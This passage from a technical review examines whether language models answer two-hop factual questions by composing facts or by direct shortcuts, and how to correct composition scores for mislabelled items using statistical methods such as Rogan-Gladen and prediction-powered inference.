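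A direct test would be to label each original answer as composition or shortcut, then edit the first fact and compare how often the answers in each group change to match the edit. None of these studies does this. Ju and colleagues sorted the outcomes by co-occurrence rather than by their neuron measure.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* reports the closest result. Across three models and three training methods that left the bridge largely unchanged, the edited models correctly answered 36% to 45% of two-hop questions when the bridge resembled the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% otherwise. Nearly all the edited models could state the new fact, so the hidden states predicted something that the single-hop answers did not. These readings predict whether an edit will carry over to a two-hop question, but they were taken from the edited models, so they can't show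 how the models answered before the edit.

Whether a label can predict anything also depends on the method used to read the model's internal state. Qwen2.5-7B could name who wrote each of 1,302 works, and the logit lens usually found the author's name where the model was about to output it. But at the bridge position in a two-hop question, the lens ranked the author among the top ten words for at most 0.1% of items at any layer from 8 to 26. A label based on that reading would be "not composed" for practically every item, so it would vary too little to predict anything.

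Even if a label varies across items, testing whether it predicts which answers follow an edit requires an effective editing method. Suppose half of the right answers are composed, and the label is as informative as Patchscopes finding the bridge in LLaMA 2 7B, which happens for 56% of composed items and 41% of others. If 80% of composed answers and no direct ones follow the edit, 46% of the items labelled "composed" would follow it, compared with 34% of the rest. A tester would need about 260 items in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only 35% of composed answers follow the edit, the rates would be 20% and 15%, and the tester would need about 820 items in each group.

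An easier check changes only the question, replacing its first entity with one that has a different bridge. Shi found that Qwen2.5-7B still gave its original answer on 7.9% of such questions, presumably because it was ignoring the entity or treating both entities alike. This check detects guesses based on the relations, but not shortcuts tied to a particular entity, such as a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono.

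### Rewording and new combinations

The labels also imply that a model should answer reworded or recombined questions more reliably when the original item was composed than when it was a shortcut. If a model reaches Ono through a representation of Lennon, other descriptions of him, such as "whoever recorded Imagine", should lead to the same representation. The model should also be able to use that representation to answer other questions about Lennon, including questions about facts it learns later. A memorised link may depend on the exact wording and helps only with questions about the performer's wife.

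Ju and colleagues' three wordings allow a rough test of the first part, and the result goes against it. With every editor, the old answers (the supposed shortcuts) were more stable across wordings than the new answers (the supposed compositions). In GPT-J, items that produced the old answer at least once did so in all three wordings 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 51% to 62% for new answers. In LLaMA-2, the figures were 46% to 48% for old answers and 30% to 39% for new ones.

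This doesn't refute the forecast, because some of the old answers were probably composed and because edits are sensitive to wording. With the simple ROME formula, a reworded prompt whose subject vector is k′ receives the fraction (k·k′)/(k·k) of the intended change. He and colleagues found that the similarity between the vectors for original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.8 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 25. If the vectors have the same length, a reworded question would receive about half of the intended change at layer 25.

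When the edit reaches the bridge, rewording seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. About three-quarters of Shi's test questions described the bridge in words never used in training. With the extra loss term, Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of these correctly and 75% of the others, and two other models did almost equally well on both groups.

The same method also helped with new combinations. After Shi rewrote facts the model already knew, its accuracy rose from 75% to 89% on questions with an unfamiliar second relation and an unfamiliar description of the bridge. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%. These results suggest that a usable bridge representation supports recombination, but they compare training methods, not items with different labels.

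Zhang and colleagues found a similar connection in their small transformer. They replaced the bridge's hidden state in a two-hop question with a state for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, when the model was answering from memory, the replacement usually made it answer incorrectly. The model began to answer correctly with the replaced state at about the time it began to answer new combinations. A bridge representation that was the same across contexts was a good sign that the model could recombine facts.

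But it was no guarantee, because the model also had to be trained on the second fact as a second hop. For facts it had not been trained on in this way, its upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. So a correct "composed" label on one question would not mean that the model could combine the same bridge with every other fact it knows.

In pretrained models, the idea that the labels predict generalisation is still largely untested. Khandelwal and Pavlick say that composition should intuitively generalise better than a direct mapping, but that they didn't test this.

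### Does the route matter?

One view is that a benchmark of composition should give credit only for composition, mainly because direct links don't scale. In a world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, there are 40,000 single facts but 800,000 two-hop questions. A model that composes needs only the single facts, while one that relies on direct links must learn each combination separately and relearn many of them when one fact changes. If its correct answers come from combinations that happened to be common in its training text, its score is weak evidence of how it would do on other combinations.

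The opposing view is that a reliable direct mapping is knowledge like any other. People don't work out their grandmother's name by first recalling which parent is her child. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* makes a similar point about "mother tongue", which a model could treat as one relation or as the language of a person's home country. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results are consistent with this view. Their models seemed to treat some two-step tasks as single relations, and accuracy depended only weakly on whether an intermediate was visible. On this view, requiring Lennon to be visible penalises the model for not working the way a person would on paper.

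This objection is strong against labels that require a readable bridge, since the logit lens can barely detect Qwen2.5-7B's bridges even though the model gets some of the questions right. It is weaker against labels based on causal tests, which require only that the answer depends on information about the bridge, stored in any form. The first view has a weakness too, because Zhang and colleagues' model composed some answers but still failed on many new combinations.

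Which view is more useful depends on what the score is for. Someone choosing a model to answer questions like those in the benchmark, about facts that rarely change, can ignore the route and measure accuracy on a fresh sample of questions in several wordings. A company that plans to update its model has more reason to care about the route, because direct links could preserve outdated answers. But it can check for this by editing some facts and seeing whether the answers change, which also tests its editing method.

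The route matters most when someone uses the score as evidence that a model can combine facts nobody has combined before. A direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono is no evidence of this ability, however reliable the link is. The route also matters when researchers compare two models' ability to compose, because the one trained on more text about famous couples could score higher without being better at composing.

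## How would the labels change a multi-hop accuracy score?

On an ordinary benchmark, a model gets as much credit for reciting "Yoko Ono" as for reaching that answer through John Lennon. Testers could use item labels to give credit only for composition, but the result depends on how they use the labels in the score and how often the labels are wrong.

### Candidate scores

The simplest version is a composed score, which counts an item only if the answer is right and has the label "composed":

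composed score = (right and labelled composed) / (all questions) = accuracy × labelled share.

Here the labelled share is the share of right answers labelled "composed". If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 of those answers have the label, its labelled share is 50% and its composed score, out of all 100 questions, is 30%.

This version treats a doubtful label the same as a clear one. A weighted score instead counts each right answer by the probability w that the model composed it:

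weighted score = (sum of w over the right answers) / (all questions).

Weak readings produce weights that add little information. For LLaMA 2 7B, a Patchscopes reading moved the probability of composition from 50% to only 58% or 43%. With those weights, every right answer would count for about half, so the weighted score would be close to half the raw accuracy whatever the readings were. The weighting would mostly reflect the 50% the tester started with.

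A third candidate is accuracy on composed items only:

(right and labelled composed) / (all labelled composed).

Accuracy on only the questions labelled as composed is always 100%, because a route counts as composed only if it produces the correct answer. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the model does when it tries to compose. A tester could label attempted compositions instead, but the signals tend to be weaker when the attempt fails. For example, the second-hop neurons in the knowledge-neuron study promote the right answer, so they are probably less active when the model gives a wrong one.

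Suppose a model tries to compose 60 answers and gets 40 right, and the tester recognises 36 of the 40 successes as attempts at composition but only five of the 20 failures. The score would be 36/41, or 88%, when the true success rate is 40/60, or 67%.

### A worked example

The labels based on knowledge neurons make it possible to calculate a composed score, which multiplies the accuracy by the labelled share. Both figures therefore have to cover the same questions. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* takes both from the same 1,072 questions.

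| Model | Right answers | Accuracy | Labelled "composed" | Labelled share | Composed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 687 | 64.1% | 383 | 55.75% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 509 | 47.5% | 308 | 60.51% | 28.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 740 | 69.0% | 532 | 71.89% | 49.6% |

The models rank in the same order by composed score as by accuracy, but the gaps between them change a lot. LLaMA3-8B leads Mistral-7B by 4.9 points in accuracy and 13.9 in composed score. Mistral-7B's lead over LLaMA2-7B shrinks from 16.6 points in accuracy to 7.0 in composed score.

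Since the models can recall both facts for every question, these accuracies are also their latent composability on this set. Mistral-7B's compositionality gap is 36%, and it would be 64% if only the labelled answers counted as successes.

### Correcting for wrong labels

These scores assume that every label is right. In practice, the labelled share combines composed answers that the method recognised with direct answers that it mislabelled:

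labelled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

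Nobody has measured the error rates of the knowledge-neuron labels, so the rates used here are only illustrative. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share for Mistral-7B is

(0.5575 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.515.

The shares for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B are 0.610 and 0.838. Multiplying each model's share by its accuracy gives composed scores of 33.0% for Mistral-7B, 29.0% for LLaMA2-7B and 57.8% for LLaMA3-8B. The correction lowers Mistral-7B's score, barely changes LLaMA2-7B's and raises LLaMA3-8B's, because at these error rates the two kinds of error cancel out when the labelled share is 60%.

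A weighted score based on the same rates gives the same result. For Mistral-7B, a "composed" label would be right 74% of the time, and 23% of the answers that don't get the label would also be composed. With these weights, about 353 of the 1,072 answers are composed, or 33.0%. Both calculations start from the same assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, the formula gives LLaMA3-8B a true share of 1.05, which is impossible. Even if the model had composed all 740 of its right answers, a method with a sensitivity of 0.7 should label about 518 of them, and the study labelled 532. Chance could explain the 14 extra labels, but only if the model composed nearly everything it got right. More likely, the assumed rates are wrong for this model. The formula gives a possible value only when the labelled share is between 1 − specificity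 and the sensitivity.

Researchers sometimes replace an impossible result with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The judge's false-positive rate was 3.2%, and the paper set the corrected share to zero whenever the labelled share was below that. This is reasonable when the error rates come from a calibration set, as they did there, from 164 pairs. When the rates are guesses, testers should report the impossible value, because it is evidence against the guesses.

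### How the uncertainty grows

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one whose labels contain no information about the route. The formula divides any error in the labelled share by J, so an error doubles when J is 0.5.

Many readings of the bridge entity would do much worse. If we again treat right answers as composed and wrong ones as not composed, Patchscopes has a J of 0.15 for LLaMA 2 7B. A one-point change in the labelled share would then change the corrected share by almost seven points. For LLaMA 3 8B, J is zero, so the formula has no solution. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that labels are better than random guessing.

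The error rates are also estimates, which adds uncertainty to the corrected share. If a tester had measured 0.8 on 400 planted compositions and 0.7 on 400 planted shortcuts, the 95% interval for Mistral-7B's share would widen from 52% to 59% before correction to 42% to 61% after it.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* calculates such intervals by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers redrew their sample of papers and both error rates, then applied the formula. Researchers testing two-hop labels could redraw whole groups of questions that share a bridge entity, since a method that misreads Lennon on one question may well misread him on others.

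*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also shortens the interval by choosing how many calibration items of each kind to use. If LLaMA3-8B composed 84% of its right answers, an error in the sensitivity would matter much more than one in the specificity, so the best split of 800 planted items would be about 650 compositions and 150 shortcuts. For Mistral-7B, the best split would be close to even.

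### Reversed rankings

Error rates can change which model ranks first, even when they are the same for every model. Mistral-7B has more right answers than LLaMA2-7B, so false bridges add more to its count. If f is the false-bridge rate (1 − specificity), the formula gives Mistral-7B (383 − 687f)/J composed answers and LLaMA2-7B (308 − 509f)/J. These are equal when f is 75/178, or about 42%, and above that rate LLaMA2-7B has more composed answers, whatever the sensitivity. Biran and colleagues found the bridge in 41% to 78% of wrong answers, depending on the model, so false-bridge rates above 42% are realistic for at least one method.

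The order of the models can also reverse if the error rates differ slightly between them. If specificity stays at 0.7 for LLaMA2-7B but is 0.6 for Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B's corrected score falls from 33.0% to 25.2%, below LLaMA2-7B's 29.0%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower when two other language models judged the answers. Applying one shared set of error rates to both models increased these deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

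Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left little information. With one judge, the interval ran from one model being 64 points behind the other to being 53 points ahead. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar result for two conditions in an interactive test of language models. Correcting each condition separately reduced an apparent gap of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

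Comparing models with similar scores is risky even when the judge seems adequate. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were only 0.3 points apart, and the judges' J values were moderate and didn't clearly differ between the two models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

### Adding a few causal tests

Testers can avoid assuming any error rates by measuring the labels' errors on the benchmark itself. They use a cheap method to label every item and run a costly causal test, such as the bridge swap, on a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a formula for combining the results:

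estimate = (labelled share of untested items) − (average of label − test result, over tested items).

Labels and test results count as 1 for "composed" and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester runs the bridge swap on 100 of Mistral-7B's 687 right answers. The labeling method marks 56 of those 100 answers and 56% of the other 587 as "composed", but only 50 of the 100 pass the swap. The labels are therefore six percentage points too high on the tested answers, so the estimated share of right answers that are composed is 56% − 6%, or 50%.

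The estimate is right on average however bad the labels are, provided that the causal test is accurate. But bad labels make it less precise. With n tested and N untested items, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (label − test result) / n + variance of labels / N).

If the labels have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, the interval is about ±10.5 points. Using the 100 swaps alone would give ±9.8, so the tester would do slightly better to ignore the labels. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the interval would shrink to ±6.0.

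*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by choosing how much weight to give the labels. For a simple share, the estimate becomes

(share of tested items that pass) + λ × (labelled share of untested items − labelled share of tested items).

Setting λ to 0 removes the labels' influence, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best λ in the example is about 0.43, which gives an interval of ±8.7 points. The tester would need about 128 swaps to get the same precision without labels, so labelling all 687 answers saves about 28 swaps. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and the estimate relies on the causal tests alone.

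The method was also the most reliable in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

The tested items must be a random sample, so the tester can't pick the questions where a swap is easiest to carry out. The tester also shouldn't use the tested items to train a probe or set its threshold, because the labels would then look more accurate on those items than they are on the rest. When there are too few tested items to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) offers a way to use them both to train the probe and to measure its errors. The tester trains several versions of the probe, each leaving out a different part of the tested items, and measures each version's errors on the part it left out.

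To compare two models, the tester can draw one random sample from all 1,072 questions and use it for both. An item counts as 1 only if the model answers correctly and the answer passes the swap test. Wrong answers count as 0, so they don't need to be tested.

### Bounds when the error rates are unknown

Prediction-powered inference estimates how many answers would pass the causal test. If self-repair hides the effect of a swap on some composed answers, the estimate will undercount composed answers.

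*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) deals with the same problem in medicine, where researchers judge a new test by comparing it with an older one that also makes mistakes. Even if they know how often the older test is wrong, they can calculate only a range for how often the new one is, because the two tests may be wrong about the same patients or different ones. If the causal test's error rates are known, it is simpler to run that test on a random sample and correct its results directly.

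A range is also possible when testers know the error rates only roughly. In the Rogan-Gladen formula, assuming a higher sensitivity lowers the true share, and assuming a higher specificity raises it. Suppose the sensitivity lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. The lowest and highest shares for Mistral-7B are then

(0.5575 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.315 and (0.5575 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.715.

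The composed scores would be 20% to 46% for Mistral-7B, 19% to 38% for LLaMA2-7B and 44% to 69% for LLaMA3-8B. These ranges allow for different error rates in each model. They almost establish that LLaMA3-8B composed the most answers, since its range barely overlaps with Mistral-7B's, but the other two could be in either order.

Wide bounds can still rule out strong claims. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) used partial knowledge of test accuracy to set limits on how many people had been infected early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and those limits ruled out some of the bolder speculation of the time. Here, the bounds would rule out the claim that LLaMA3-8B got most of its right answers through direct routes, because the lower bound on the share it got by composition is 64%.

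### Models that outsiders can't read

Only the company that runs a closed model can produce such labels for it. The readouts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* come from Anthropic's Claude models, while those the public can browse on the website Neuronpedia come from open models. A company could publish a composed share for its model, but outsiders couldn't check it. They also couldn't substitute labels from an open model, which may have reached the same answers in a different way.

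Outsiders can instead measure composition by accuracy on questions that make shortcuts unlikely, such as those in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. In the second, Greenblatt joined unrelated facts and tried to avoid descriptions such as "17th US president", which a model can turn into Andrew Johnson almost as soon as it reads the words, effectively leaving only one hop. Scores on such questions show how well a closed model can compose, but they can't be used to correct its score on an existing benchmark.

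### Answers with written reasoning

Finding Lennon in the hidden states shows very little once the model has written his name. For example, when Mistral-7B also saw worked examples of written reasoning, the share labelled using knowledge neurons rose from 56% to 91%, but silencing the neurons for both facts spoiled 50% of its right answers, down from 77%. The same happened in the other two models. The labels suggested that the models relied more on recalling both facts, even though they seemed to rely less on those neurons when the neurons were silenced.

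The researchers suggest that written reasoning encourages self-repair. A model that has written "General Motors" may also be able to take the name from its own text. Either way, the share of answers labeled as composed isn't comparable with and without written reasoning.

A tester can check written answers more directly by changing "John Lennon" to "Dolly Parton" in the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes "Carl Dean", it depended on the written bridge. The test doesn't require access to hidden states, but the model's provider has to let testers supply the beginning of a response.

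### Longer chains

A two-hop chain has one bridge entity, a three-hop chain has two and a four-hop chain has three, so the tester has more chances to miss one in a longer chain. Suppose the tester labels an item "composed" only after finding every bridge, and has an 80% chance of finding each bridge the model used. If the misses are independent, the sensitivity is 0.8 for two hops, 0.64 for three and 0.51 for four.

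These misses could look like a failure of the model. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, which has questions of up to four hops. Among questions whose single facts the model knew, it correctly answered 59% with two hops, 41% with three and 41% with four. Even if the model composed all of those correct answers, the labels would give composed scores of 47% for two hops, 26% for three and 21% for four. The fall from 26% to 21% would come entirely from the labelling.

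The specificity is harder to predict. A tester who must find several bridges is less likely to find them all by accident. But a model can use one bridge and skip another, and the labels "composed" and "not composed" don't cover that case. A four-hop question has eight possible combinations of used and skipped bridges.

Testers also can't count on the bridges appearing in order. On two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues found the bridge at the end of the subject around layer 5 of Llama 3 8B and the answer at the last token around layer 10. But on four-hop questions, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at 5.6. They suggest that the model can recall the later entities from the rest of the question without working through each hop.

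They also disrupted hidden states to see which ones the answers depended on. In GPT-J, a weaker model, disrupting the early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disrupting them at the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the subject mattered much more. The share of answers that come from such direct recall may therefore differ between models and grow with the number of hops, so a tester would need a separate error rate for each model and chain length.

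Some multi-step questions combine facts that a model can recall in parallel rather than in a chain. Greenblatt asked for the sum of the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death, and both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On similar questions, asking for the element whose atomic number equals the sum reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 89% to 36% and Opus 4.5's from 86% to 7%. A "composed" label for these questions would have to cover both numbers and their sum.

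### What to report

A report should give the raw accuracy first, so readers can see what the labels changed. It should then give the composed share with its interval and the number of right answers that remain undecided. The table gives these figures for the three models, using the illustrative bounds above. The last three columns are percentages of all questions and add up to the accuracy.

| Model | Raw accuracy | Composed share of right answers | Composed, at least | Not composed, at least | Undecided |
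|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 31.5–71.5% | 20.2% | 18.3% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 41.0–81.0% | 19.5% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 69.0% | 63.8–100% | 44.0% | 0% | 25.0% |

These ranges account only for the unknown error rates. Sampling error in the labels would move each end of the range for Mistral-7B's composed score by up to about five points.

Individual items can also be undecided, for instance when a bridge swap fails its controls, and dropping them can make the composed share misleading. If 300 of Mistral-7B's 687 right answers passed the swap, 200 failed and 187 were undecided, dropping the undecided ones would give a composed share of 60%, but the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

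Fiedler's checklist for model-graded evaluations covers most of the other information readers need. Testers should name the correction they used, say whether the models shared one set of error rates, and give the number of calibration items. They should also report J for each model and the difference between models, with intervals. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.
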